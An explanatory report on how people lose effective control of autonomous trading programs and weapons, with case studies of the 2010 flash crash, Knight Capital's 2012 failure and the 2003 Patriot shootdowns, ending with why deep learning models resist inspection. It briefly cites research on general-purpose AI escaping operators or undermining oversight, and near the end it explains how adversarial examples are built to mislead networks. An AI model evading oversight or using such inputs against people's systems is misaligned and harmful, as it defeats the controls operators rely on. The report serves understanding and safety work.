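# Loss of effective human control over autonomous systems in financial and military AI

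## What does it take for people to control an autonomous system?

An autonomous system is a machine or program that selects and carries out actions without a person approving each one. Banks and trading firms use them to buy and sell securities, sometimes thousands of times a second. Armed forces use them to shoot down incoming missiles and, increasingly, to look for targets. People have effective control over an autonomous system when they can roughly predict what it will do, see what it is doing, and change or stop it before it causes serious harm. They can lose control of a very advanced machine, but also of a short program that any engineer could read, if the program runs fast enough and can trade real money or fire live ammunition.

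Some writers use "autonomous" more narrowly. Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, describe a common usage in which "automatic" means a simple mechanical response, "automated" means a more complex system that follows rules, and "autonomous" applies only to machines that learn. They point out that in practice machines fall along a spectrum, and a single machine can sit at several points on it. A precision-guided munition moves and triggers by itself, but a person picks its target. The Samsung SGR-1 sentry gun finds targets with motion detectors, but it cannot move and does not fire on its own. It is therefore more useful to ask which actions a person still approves than how autonomous a weapon is overall. By that test, a fixed-rule trading program that sends ten thousand orders unprompted is as autonomous as one that learned its rules from data.

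### In, on and off the loop

A person is in the loop if they approve each action, on the loop if they supervise and can intervene, and off (or out of) the loop if they do neither. The US Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons similarly classifies weapons by the operator's role, not by how sophisticated the technology is. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, a human-supervised one lets the operator monitor and halt its engagements, and a fully autonomous one selects and engages targets with no further human intervention. The semi-autonomous class includes some "fire and forget" missiles, which nobody steers after launch, so a person can be "in the loop" by making a single decision.

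The same positions exist in trading. One trader confirms each order that the software proposes, another watches forty algorithms and can cancel their orders, and a third leaves the program running unattended. A firm can move from the first arrangement to the last just by assigning fewer people, without changing the software.

A person who must approve a system's actions may still make no difference to them. Firlej and Taeihagh quote a US delegation to the UN talks on autonomous weapons, which observed that an operator who is "only reflexively pressing a button" to approve recommended strikes exercises little judgment, if any. The legal phrase "meaningful human control" is an attempt to name what that operator lacks. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, trace the phrase to a 2013 report by the campaign group Article 36.

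### What people lose when they lose control

Much of the writing on AI and loss of control does not define control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Achieving goals requires a working cycle of sensing, deciding and intervening, and enough capacity to counter disturbances from the surroundings. A thermostat, for example, fails to control the temperature if its sensor breaks, if it takes a reading only once a day, or if the heater is too weak for a blizzard.

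Control comes in degrees, and whether it has been lost depends on whose control is meant and at what level. A brokerage can lose control of one algorithm but keep control of its business by cutting the connection to the exchange. The exchange can keep operating normally even if the brokerage goes bankrupt.

Chin and colleagues also argue that people can lose control without any AI gaining it. That separates these failures from the scenario that dominates public debate, in which an AI deliberately escapes its operators. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reserves "loss of control" for general-purpose AI systems that come to operate outside anyone's control, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible, and it adds that such systems would have to undermine oversight in sophisticated ways. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for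 Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, reviewed 19 studies on that scenario and rated it "weakly plausible". The rating grades the quality of the evidence, not the probability of the scenario, and the models studied date from mid-2025 or earlier. The review deliberately excluded the passive route, in which people delegate decisions because of competition or trust until the decisions become too complex or opaque for anyone to oversee. That route matters a great deal in finance and war, and so do sudden breakdowns of ordinary machinery. A trading algorithm can ruin its owner without any plan to avoid shutdown, because nobody switches it off in time.

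*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) distinguishes deviation, bounded loss of control and strict loss of control. As Uuk and colleagues summarise the scheme, a deviation does little damage and people can readily end it, a bounded loss does severe damage but people can still end it, and a strict loss does severe damage and is very hard to end. The playbook does not count deviations as loss of control, though it allows that some may be early warnings. This report uses the term more broadly, to include local and temporary failures. It also includes slow failures because, as *Signals in the Noise* (2026) notes, loss of control can build up through drift and dependency without any single event marking it.

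### Foreseeing, observing, intervening

A supervisor can foresee what a system will do without predicting every action. For example, a trader may not know which share a program will buy next but still know that it will never hold more than $10 million of stock. This requires a rough but sound understanding of the program and the market around it. Such an understanding is harder to form for deep learning models, which are neural networks whose behaviour comes from training data rather than written rules, because even their builders cannot tell what a network will do by examining its internals.

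The framework for human oversight in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides observation into three requirements: the relevant signs must reach the overseer, who must notice them and interpret them correctly. Delay, clutter or a badly designed display can prevent any of these even when every number on the screen is accurate.

To intervene, a person needs authority, skill, a control that works, and a system in a state they can take over. Sherry (2025) describes a pattern from aviation in which airspeed sensors freeze intermittently, the readings disagree, the autopilot disconnects, and the pilots have to take over the aircraft while receiving a stream of error messages. Chin and colleagues cite the loss of Air France Flight 447, in which ice crystals had obstructed the airspeed sensors. Pilots in that position have full formal authority over the aircraft, but that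 authority helps them very little if they cannot work out what the aircraft is doing.

A person can keep the authority and lose all three abilities. For example, an officer might have to clear 960 targeting recommendations in an eight-hour shift, or one every thirty seconds. The officer does not know how the software ranks targets, so cannot foresee its mistakes. The screen shows a location and a score but not the evidence that would expose an error. The officer may reject a recommendation, but thirty seconds is too short to find grounds for doing so. Approval is then mostly a formality, even though it carries the officer's name. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a reviewer in this position needs evidence good enough to judge by, enough time to weigh it, the right to step in and some way to change the outcome.

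Overseers also need to be alert and motivated. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) reports four requirements for an effective overseer: knowledge, the power to act, self-control (not being exhausted, for instance), and a real intention to do the job. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook signs that it is wrong, reduces both alertness and motivation. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) describes how supervisors grow overconfident because of a system's past performance and stop scrutinising its output. They are then less likely to catch a rare failure.

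Supervisors' confidence is a poor guide to whether their oversight is working. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a controlled study in which 36 people supervised an AI agent that wrote software. They felt confident while missing defects that raised no alarm, because they ran generic checks instead of tests that would have exposed the fault. Careful review also takes a lot of work, and it is hard to predict how much from a system's accuracy. The same paper cites two systems whose unaided accuracy differed by only 0.3 points. To reach the same reliability target, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's.

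### The time condition

A supervisor who understands everything can still be too late. For intervention to prevent serious harm,

$$t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{act}} < t_{\text{harm}}$$

where each term on the left is a delay and the right-hand side is the time from the start of the fault to serious harm. Safety engineers in several industries use versions of this. Sherry adds up detection time, reaction time and the machine's own response time, and compares the total with the window before a hazardous event. Car makers work with a "fault tolerant time interval", which, as *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* (2024) explains, limits how long a vehicle's safety mechanisms may take to detect a fault and react to it.

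Suppose a faulty trading program loses $2 million a second, and the firm fails once it has lost $60 million. The time to harm is then 30 seconds. If the trader needs 10 seconds to notice the fault, 25 to work out which program is responsible and decide to stop it, and 5 to cancel its orders, the program stops after 40 seconds, when the firm has lost $80 million. Practice might save a few seconds, but if the program lost money ten times faster, the firm would fail in 3 seconds, before any trader could stop it. The firm's remaining option is to set a loss limit in advance and have a machine enforce it. People then exercise control through the design, which works only if they foresaw the right limit.

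When a problem develops over hours, detection is usually the step that fails. Suppose a program slowly accumulates bonds that nobody wanted, and the holding becomes ruinous after six hours. An hourly report reveals the problem within 60 minutes, a risk manager investigates for 45 minutes, and selling the bonds without depressing their price takes two hours. The total is at most 3 hours 45 minutes, well inside the limit. If the report comes out only every six hours, the total can reach 8 hours 45 minutes, which is too late to save the firm.

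In 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. According to Chin and colleagues, the car's driving system detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but did not correctly classify her as a pedestrian or predict her path. An attentive driver can brake in that time, but one who relies on the car for a warning may react late or not at all.

All these delays vary from one occasion to the next, so averages can mislead. *Use of Expert Elicitation Guidance to Inform a Small-Scale Knowledge Judgment Application* (Coles, Baweja and Jefferson, 2024) describes how the US nuclear regulator treats the time an operator needs and the time available as probability distributions, then estimates how likely the first is to exceed the second. Suppose that, on average, a response takes 30 minutes and the operator has 45, each with a standard deviation of 10 minutes. If the two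 times vary independently and follow bell curves, the operator will be too late about one time in seven, despite an average margin of 15 minutes.

### Feedback

Harm can also speed up while people are still deciding what to do, because of a feedback loop, a cycle in which a system's output changes the input it receives next. When a microphone is placed in front of its own loudspeaker, for example, each pass through the amplifier makes the sound louder, until it becomes a howl. Similarly, programs that sell when prices fall can push prices down further and trigger more selling, as in the flash crash of May 2010, a steep fall in US share prices that largely reversed within minutes.

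Suppose that each 1% fall in price triggers selling that causes a further fall of *g*%. A first fall of *a*% then leads to another of *ag*%, which leads to another of *ag*²%, and so on. When *g* is below 1, the total is

$$a + ag + ag^2 + \dots = \frac{a}{1-g}$$

With *g* = 0.5, an initial fall of 1% grows to 2%, and with *g* = 0.9 it grows to 10%. When *g* is 1 or more, the later falls never shrink and the total grows without limit. Real market falls are limited because prices cannot drop below zero, and bargain hunters usually start buying well before then, which in effect lowers *g* partway through. The formula illustrates the mechanism but is not a forecast.

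Even so, it shows why feedback surprises people. When *g* is close to 1, a small error in estimating it has a large effect. At 0.95, the same 1% shock ends as a 20% fall, twice as large as at 0.9. No single firm can measure *g* by testing its own program, because the number depends on how everyone else's programs react. The loop also runs at machine speed. With *g* = 0.9, a 1% fall takes 21 further rounds of selling to reach 9%. If people place the orders and each round lasts ten minutes, that takes three and a half hours. If each round lasts half a second, it takes about ten seconds, and the time condition fails because people don't have time to think before acting.

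### Two kinds of failure

People can lose control of an autonomous system in two ways, which need different remedies. One is that the system may leave its design boundary, the conditions and limits it was built and tested for. For example, a trading program tested on days when prices moved by up to 3% may run on a day when they move by 10%, and its rules then produce orders that nobody examined. The Congressional Research Service describes a US weapons directive that tries to guard against this by requiring weapons to complete their engagements within a set time, area and other operational limits, or else to break off or ask the operator before continuing. A weapon can check the time or its position more easily than a limit its sensors do not measure, such as whether the objects in view still resemble the ones in the tests.

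Even under the conditions its builders tested, a system may pursue a misspecified objective, a goal that differs from what its owners or the public want. Consider a trading program whose objective is profit over the past thirty days. It settles on a strategy that earns $100,000 on 99 days out of 100 and loses $20 million on the other. Over a hundred days, the owner can expect to lose about $10 million, but a thirty-day trial has roughly a three in four chance of showing a profit every day. An alarm for unusual conditions would not go off, because the conditions are the ones the builders tested. A supervisor who could monitor the program closely and had plenty of time to stop it would see no reason to do so.

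## How did trading programs and missile batteries get out of control before deep learning?

People were losing control of automated systems well before those systems learned from data. In three cases that investigators have reconstructed in unusual detail, the programs followed rules that people had written. These cases are the flash crash in US shares on 6 May 2010, the trading failure that cost the brokerage Knight Capital about $460 million in 45 minutes in 2012, and the downing of two allied aircraft by US Patriot missiles during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

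### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large US companies and was then worth about $50,000. Markets had been falling all day on news of the European debt crisis. The staffs of the two US market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), investigated the crash together and published *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), whose summary appears in MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010). They found that by 2:30 p.m., standing offers to buy E-minis had shrunk from nearly $6 billion to $2.65 billion, so a large sale would lower the price more than it would have in the morning.

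At 2:32 the mutual fund company Waddell & Reed started a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it owned. The program was set to target a selling rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. In an earlier sale on this scale, the company had entered some orders by hand and used several programs that took account of price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell. On 6 May the whole order took about 20 minutes.

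Volume is a poor guide to how much a market can absorb, because the same contract can change hands many times. Suppose that other traders' unrelated business comes to 10,000 contracts a minute, and that each contract the program sells changes hands *k* more times within the minute. If the program sells *x* contracts in one minute, in the next it sells

$$x' = 0.09\,\bigl(10{,}000 + (1+k)\,x\bigr)$$

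The program's pace settles at about 990 contracts a minute with no resales, 1,960 with five and 9,000 with nine. Above about ten resales it never settles, because each contract the program sells leads it to sell more than one further contract. This is the feedback loop described earlier, with volume in place of price. The real market was messier, but the program did speed up as volume rose. It sold about 35,000 contracts in the 13 minutes to 2:45, at about 2,700 a minute. It sold the remaining 40,000 by about 2:51, at roughly 7,000 a minute.

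Many of the first contracts went to high-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade in fractions of a second and seldom hold large positions for long. They built up a holding of about 3,300 contracts, then sold about 2,000 of them between 2:41 and 2:44, while the price fell 3%. With few other buyers left, their programs began passing contracts back and forth among themselves, which the staff called a "hot-potato" effect. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, these firms traded over 27,000 contracts but increased their combined holding by only about 200. A trader watching only volume could have missed that offers to buy had fallen to $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level. The price dropped a further 1.7% in 15 seconds.

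At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017), in *The Flash Crash*, explain that the exchange designed it to interrupt chains of stop orders, which are instructions to sell once the price falls to a set level. During the pause traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades took place. An auction then set the price at which trading resumed. More buyers appeared, and by 3:08 the E-mini was back near its earlier level. Five seconds is too short for a person to work out what is wrong with a market, so if the pause stopped the fall, it probably did so by letting orders collect and then matching them together, while the programs reset.

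By then the trouble had spread to individual shares. The fall in prices triggered pauses that firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell had built into their trading programs. Staff then had to decide whether to resume. Some suspected faulty data, and some feared a catastrophe they had not yet heard about. Many withdrew from the market altogether. Sell orders were then filled at "stub quotes", prices as low as a cent that firms post only because they must always quote something. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture traded at $39.98 at 2:46, at one cent at 2:49 and at $39.51 by 2:50.

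More than 20,000 trades, in over 300 securities, were made at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40. After the close, the exchanges and FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, agreed to cancel all of them. This protected people whose shares had sold for a cent, but the prospect of cancellation also gave firms a reason to stay out of the market during the fall, because a firm that bought one security and sold another as a hedge could not know whether both trades would stand.

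### The dispute over the cause

The regulators' staff treated the sell program as the trigger, in a market already short of buyers. Their figures make this plausible. Between 2:32 and 2:45, traders reducing their holdings sold about 30,000 more contracts than long-term buyers bought, and the program alone sold 35,000. But the program sold fastest after 2:45, while prices were rising, so its selling could have caused such a large fall only while buyers were scarce.

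The speed of the selling probably mattered as well as its size, and the program's 9% rule set no limit on speed. Kyle and Obizhaeva (2023) compared the price falls in several crashes with those that a general model of trading would predict from the amount sold. The 2010 drop was somewhat larger than predicted, and they suggest that selling too quickly may have made it worse.

Many investors blamed the high-frequency traders for the crash. Kirilenko and colleagues tested this with records that identified the account behind every E-mini trade on 6 May and the three days before. Together, the high-frequency traders and slower market makers never held more than 6,000 contracts, so they could not have absorbed an order for 75,000. The high-frequency traders tended to trade just ahead of price moves. On the three earlier days they made about 34% of the sales that took up other traders' standing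 offers to buy, but 55% of such sales in the last 100 contracts before the price dropped a step. On the day of the crash they behaved in much the same way, and the link between their holdings and the price did not change significantly as the price fell. An alarm that looked for unusual behaviour in their programs would therefore have had little to detect. In a 2014 draft, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that these firms did not cause the crash but made it worse by demanding immediate trades when buyers were scarce.

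Other research suggests that the link between markets broke first. Arbitrage traders normally buy the E-mini when it is cheaper than SPY, a fund that tracks the same index, and sell SPY at the same time. This keeps the prices together and lets a seller in one market reach buyers in the other. In another paper called *The Flash Crash* (2019), Menkveld and Yueshen argue from evidence they call "suggestive" that this link failed, leaving the fund that was selling E-minis with a much smaller group of buyers. Yueshen reports in INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash* that the shares whose prices first diverged between exchanges were also the first to crash. The estimated cost to the selling fund was between $98.6 million and $229.8 million. The regulators' staff had said that arbitrage traders carried the selling from futures into shares. Both accounts can be true at different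 minutes, but they point to different remedies because the link between markets is a danger in the staff's account and a protection in Menkveld and Yueshen's.

In 2015 US authorities named another suspect in the crash, Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded futures from London. They accused him of "spoofing", which means placing orders with no intention of trading in order to mislead others about supply and demand. The CFTC (2015) alleged that his program had put close to $200 million of downward pressure on the E-mini for more than two hours before the crash. According to Hedgeweek, the later court order found that his orders made up 20 to 29% of all sell orders on the book and that only 81 contracts traded. The CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016) records that Sarao admitted contributing to the order imbalance that day and that the court imposed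 more than $38 million in penalties and repayments. The Los Angeles Times's *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) reports that a judge later sentenced him to a year of home detention, citing "extraordinary cooperation" with the government.

Sarao's admission establishes what he did but is little evidence of how far it moved the price. A third paper called *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016) examined the full book of E-mini orders millisecond by millisecond. It found the imbalance only at prices well away from the market, where such orders had almost no effect on later prices, and judged it "highly unlikely" that Sarao's orders caused the crash. The timing is consistent with this view, since his orders came off the book at 2:40, just before the steepest part of the fall. Spoofing may still have made some buyers more cautious, and Aldrich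 and colleagues accept that this can't be ruled out. On this evidence, the large, fast sale explains more of the crash than the spoofing does.

Aldrich and colleagues also question whether the five-second pause ended the crash. Reports of SPY trades were reaching the market later and later as prices fell. Once the delay reached 90 seconds, the reporting system began marking the trades as late, and the recovery started right afterwards. Traders may have returned because they could trust the data again. The researchers call this preliminary.

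The rule that governed the sale was one sentence long, and anyone at Waddell & Reed could have read it, but they could not have learned from it how other firms' programs would respond. Those programs were secret, and Aldrich and colleagues note that analysts still had no access to their specifications years later. Even a regulator with access to every program would have had to simulate thousands of accounts trading with one another to predict the effect of the sale.

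### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

All the software that failed at Knight Capital belonged to the firm itself. Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Its SMARS router split customers' "parent" orders into smaller "child" orders and sent those to exchanges. The fullest account is the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

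The fault went back nine years, to 2003, when Knight stopped using a SMARS function called Power Peg but left it on its servers. Power Peg sent child orders until a counter showed that the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight's programmers moved the counter to an earlier point in the software and did not retest Power Peg. After that change, if anyone switched Power Peg on, it would keep sending child orders even after the parent order was complete.

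In July 2012 Knight prepared SMARS for a new trading program at the New York Stock Exchange. Knight's programmers meant to replace Power Peg with new code, and they reused the flag that had once activated Power Peg. A technician then mistakenly copied the new code to only seven of the eight SMARS servers. Nobody checked the work, and no written procedure required a check. The flag now activated the new code on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth.

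From about 8:01 on the morning of 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. When the market opened at 9:30, the eighth server began processing customers' orders and kept sending child orders for each one. Another part of Knight's software recorded that the parent orders were complete but did not pass this on to SMARS. In about 45 minutes, 212 small retail orders produced 4 million trades in 397 million shares. Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold short about $3.15 billion of others.

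Senior staff noticed almost immediately that the positions were growing. The trades were going into an account that held positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the trades came from. The account had a $2 million limit, but no mechanism stopped orders when the account exceeded it. The monitoring screen did not show the limit and fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight's technicians looked for the fault while the router kept trading. Suspecting the new code, they removed it from the seven servers where it worked, and the flag then activated Power Peg on those servers too.

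Knight's final loss of $460 million averaged $10.2 million a minute over the 45 minutes. Ten months earlier, the firm had easily survived a different error that cost it nearly $7.5 million. At that rate, staff would have had to notice the fault, decide what to do and stop the router within 44 seconds to keep the new loss that small. They had a little less than ten minutes to keep it under $100 million. They could have met the time condition from the previous section for the larger figure, but only if someone had been ready to disconnect the router before understanding the fault. Knight had no procedure for when to do that.

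An automatic control could have acted much faster than people. Knight's unwanted positions grew by an average of nearly $150 million a minute, so they would have passed the account's $2 million limit in about a second. If that limit had been able to block orders, the episode would have been minor. Knight already had similar automatic shutdowns for some strategies of one trading group. People also had far more time to act before the market opened than after. The first warning e-mail arrived 89 minutes before the 9:30 opening, and the fault cost nothing during that time.

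Knight's programmers could have read the rules that failed. The new code was correct, so a reviewer who studied only the new code would have found no error. Finding the fault required comparing the eighth server with the others, or noticing that Power Peg no longer had a working counter. According to the SEC, a simple second check of the installation could have prevented the losses. After the earlier $7.5 million error, Knight had fixed the system involved without asking whether its other systems could also send faulty orders. The firm paid $12 million in the first case the SEC (2013) brought under its rule on brokers' access to markets.

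### Patriot missiles in Iraq, 2003

Patriot is a US air defence system that tracks objects by radar and fires missiles at those it classifies as threats. In Iraq its task was to stop ballistic missiles, but it could also defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Defense Department, judged Patriot's performance a substantial success overall. Its crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none caused damage.

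Patriot batteries also shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three aircrew, as the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) (2017) recounts. The system had classified one aircraft as an anti-radiation missile and the other as a ballistic missile. Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths* reports a third incident, in which a Patriot system mistakenly tracked another US fighter and the pilot bombed the radar, thinking the battery was an enemy one.

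Patriot sorted objects by comparing their speed, height and path with programmed descriptions of each threat. According to the British Ministry of Defence's inquiry into the loss of the Tornado, the description of an anti-radiation missile covered types from all over the world, though it could have been limited to those Iraq might have had. A separate electronic system was supposed to identify friendly aircraft by their coded replies to a radio signal. The Defense Science Board found that this system performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises. The panel was puzzled that nobody had fixed it.

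Patriot can fire automatically unless the crew stops it (people "on the loop"), or wait for the crew to approve each launch (people "in the loop"). In both modes, the crew depends largely on the same on-screen classification. The Defense Science Board found that in 2003 the procedures were "largely automatic" and the Army had trained crews to trust the software. Communications with other units were poor, so a battery could have little outside information to check its radar against.

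The Army had designed these procedures for heavy missile attacks. In Iraq, allied aircraft flew 41,000 missions during the 30 days in which those nine missiles arrived. If the software mistook one flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would raise about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would concern friendly aircraft. With 900 missiles and 100 flights, the same error rate would almost never produce a false alarm, and a crew would be right to trust the software. The crews in Iraq had been trained for conditions more like these than the ones they faced.

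According to the British inquiry, the missile crew that fired on the Tornado had about one minute to decide. The inquiry also concluded that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. This complicates the time condition, because the crew caused the harm by intervening. If the target had been an anti-radiation missile, waiting would have let it destroy the radar and perhaps kill the crew. But firing at once meant acting on a classification that might have changed within seconds.

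The Defense Science Board recommended more operator involvement and control, with changes to software, displays and training. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who spent decades working on Patriot for the Army, explained why a larger formal role may not be enough. He argued that automation had turned crews into monitors, a job people do badly when nothing happens for long periods, and that routine drills had not given them the expertise to question the machine. Freedburg (2017) likewise describes operators who could not switch quickly enough from watching the system to directing it.

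Engineers could have read Patriot's classification rules and tightened them before the war. The crews could see only the result, and outsiders cannot check how the rules worked in detail because the full Defense Science Board report remains classified. Even someone who understood the rules perfectly could not have told from them how often real aircraft would match the description of a missile, because that depended on how crowded the sky was.

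### Were these accidents "normal"?

The US sociologist Charles Perrow offered a general explanation for such disasters in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which grew out of a study of the reactor accident at Three Mile Island. He argued that technologies that combine two features will have serious accidents however carefully people run them. The first is complex interactions, where parts affect one another in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot readily see. The second is tight coupling, where steps follow one another quickly and in a fixed order, with little slack and few chances to pause or substitute. A post office is complex in places, but its staff can deal with a lost letter tomorrow, while the operators of a nuclear reactor may not have that much time to deal with a fault.

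Perrow called these accidents "normal" because they follow from how the system is built, even if they are rare. Careful management helps only so far, because complex interactions require people on the spot who can improvise, while tight coupling leaves no time to improvise and so requires rehearsed responses under central command. Perrow also warned that safety devices add parts and therefore interactions.

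The flash crash fits this theory best because it could have happened without any component breaking. The fund's program sold as its rule required, the high-frequency traders behaved much as on other days, and market makers' safety pauses worked as designed. Those pauses protected each firm but took buyers out of the market all at once, which is the sort of side effect Perrow expected from safety devices. Bart Chilton, then a CFTC commissioner, similarly wrote in *Crash Cart* (2010) that there was "no one culprit". If the exchange's five-second pause did end the fall, that also supports Perrow's theory, since a pause loosens the coupling.

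Perrow distinguished accidents that arise from unforeseeable interactions from those in which a component fails and the damage spreads along a predictable path. Knight's failure is a much weaker example of the first kind. The reused flag connected new code to old code in a way nobody at the firm had foreseen, and staff made things worse when they attempted a repair without understanding that connection. Once the market opened, the coupling was very tight. But a second technician could have found the missing installation in a routine check, and 97 e-mails pointed towards the fault before any money was at risk. Much of what happened was also predictable, because a router that sends orders without counting them will buy and sell too much.

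The Patriot shootdowns fall between the two. The Defense Science Board described "a complex chain of events and failures" and often lacked the data to establish exact causes. Yet the Army knew from exercises that the identification system was unreliable, and anyone planning the air campaign could have foreseen that the sky would be full of friendly aircraft. With so many flights, even a tiny error rate made an accident likely, so the shootdowns were normal in a statistical sense but not hard to foresee.

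The main reply to Perrow came from researchers who studied organisations that seemed to contradict his theory. In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin, Karlene Roberts and others observed US aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power plant, which all ran hazardous operations with very few serious accidents. They called these high-reliability organisations. People there trained constantly, reported their own mistakes without fear of punishment and treated small anomalies as possible signs of a larger problem. Authority also shifted during an emergency, so that even a junior sailor who saw a danger on a carrier's deck could halt flight operations. This answers part of Perrow's dilemma, since the same organisation can follow strict routine most of the time and defer to whoever knows most when the routine fails.

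Knight Capital made many of the mistakes that high-reliability organisations avoid. Its staff ignored early anomalies, drew a narrow lesson from the previous accident and had no rule that let a technician shut the system down. The habits of high-reliability organisations would also have helped the Patriot force, which had come to accept an unreliable identification system as a nuisance. High-reliability research is more useful than Perrow's in both cases because it identifies what each organisation could have done differently with the same technology.

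The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories on the US nuclear arsenal in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), which Ding (2024) calls "formative" in a study of military software accidents. Sagan found a history of near-disasters, some involving the backup systems meant to prevent them, and concluded that Perrow's theory fitted better. Secrecy and the wish to avoid blame had kept the armed forces from learning from their mistakes. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson and colleagues later criticised both camps. They argued that some of the admired organisations were not tightly coupled, since air traffic controllers keep aircraft far apart to create slack. Leveson and colleagues also distinguished reliability from safety, because a system can behave dangerously even when every component works reliably.

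The flash crash illustrates that last point. Better training at Waddell & Reed might have led someone to choose a slower program, and the staff's comparison with the earlier five-hour sale suggests that this would have helped. But the high-reliability research describes organisations with a shared chain of command, whereas the E-mini market had 15,422 active accounts that day and nobody on the trading side could tell all of them to slow down.

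## Why is a deep learning model hard to keep within its intended bounds?

Knight Capital's engineers could have found the fault in their router by reading its code and comparing its servers. Engineers cannot check a deep learning model that way, because nobody wrote its rules. Its builders choose the training data, the layout of the network and a measure of error, and an automatic procedure then sets millions to trillions of numbers. These numbers determine how the model responds to every input, including inputs its builders never tried, but the builders cannot work out those responses by reading the numbers.

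### How training sets the rule

A neural network consists of simple units called neurons, which sit in layers. In one common design, each neuron multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds the results to a constant *b*, and passes on the total if it is positive. Otherwise it passes on zero:

$$y = \max(0,\; w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b)$$

Suppose a neuron in a trading model multiplies a measure of recent price rises by 0.8 and a measure of recent selling by −0.5, then adds the results, with no constant. Inputs of 2 and 1 give 1.1, which the neuron passes on. Inputs of 1 and 2 give −0.2, which it replaces with zero. The next layer takes these outputs as its inputs, and the last layer produces the answer, such as a score for buying or the probability that a picture shows a tank. Without the cut-off at zero, any number of layers would amount to a single weighted sum.

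Training usually starts from random weights. A program runs an example through the network, measures the error in the output, and calculates whether raising or lowering each weight would reduce that error. It then moves every weight a small step in the direction that reduces it. For example, suppose a network has a single weight of 1, which multiplies its input. If the input is 2 and the right answer is 6, the output is 2 and the squared error is 16. The slope of the error with respect to the weight is −16, so raising the weight reduces the error. A step of 0.05 times the size of the slope adds 0.8 to the weight, making it 1.8. The output becomes 3.6 and the squared error drops to 5.76. Developers repeat this process over millions or billions of examples.

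Reading a trillion weights at one per second would take more than 31,000 years. Even a small network is hard to interpret, because each weight's effect depends on all the weights before and after it. Very different tables of weights can also encode the same rule, since swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their connections, doesn't change any output.

Researchers hoped at first to find neurons that each stood for one concept, but they came to think that a single neuron could help represent several unrelated concepts. In a made-up example from Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, neurons 1 and 2 firing together might mean "cat", 1 and 3 "chair", and 2 and 3 "bread", so an observer watching only neuron 1 would learn very little. Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread* calls this apparent overlap "polysemanticity".

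This matters mainly because a model that does well on one input cannot be relied on to do about as well on similar ones.

### Tiny changes to the input

A deep learning model is hard to keep within its intended bounds partly because tiny changes to its input can cause serious errors. More than a decade ago, researchers discovered that they could make a network misclassify a picture with high confidence by altering it too slightly for people to notice. Many researchers at first blamed these altered inputs, called adversarial examples, on the networks' complicated, nonlinear shape. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argued instead that the main cause was that networks behave too much like plain weighted sums.

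Their argument needs only one line of algebra. If someone shifts each input by at most *e*, and chooses the direction of each shift to match the sign of its weight, every shift pushes the output the same way. The output then moves by

$$e\,(|w_1| + |w_2| + \dots + |w_n|)$$

With 1,000 inputs, an average absolute weight of 0.1 and *e* = 0.01, the output moves by 0.01 × 1,000 × 0.1 = 1. If a program buys when its score is above zero and sells when it is below, changing each input by 0.01 can lower a score of 0.6 to −0.4 and turn a purchase into a sale. With 100,000 inputs, about as many as in a small colour photograph, the same shifts would move the output by 100.

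Random noise does far less, because most of the shifts cancel out. If every weight has a size of exactly 0.1 and each shift goes up or down by chance, the output typically moves by about 0.03, roughly a thirtieth as much. Engineers who test a model by adding random noise can therefore find it very stable and still miss how easily an opponent could mislead it. The opponent doesn't always need a copy of the model, because adversarial examples that fool one network often fool others with different designs and training data. Such opponents exist in both markets and wars. For instance, a model that uses the order book as input can be misled by spoofing of the kind Navinder Sarao practised.

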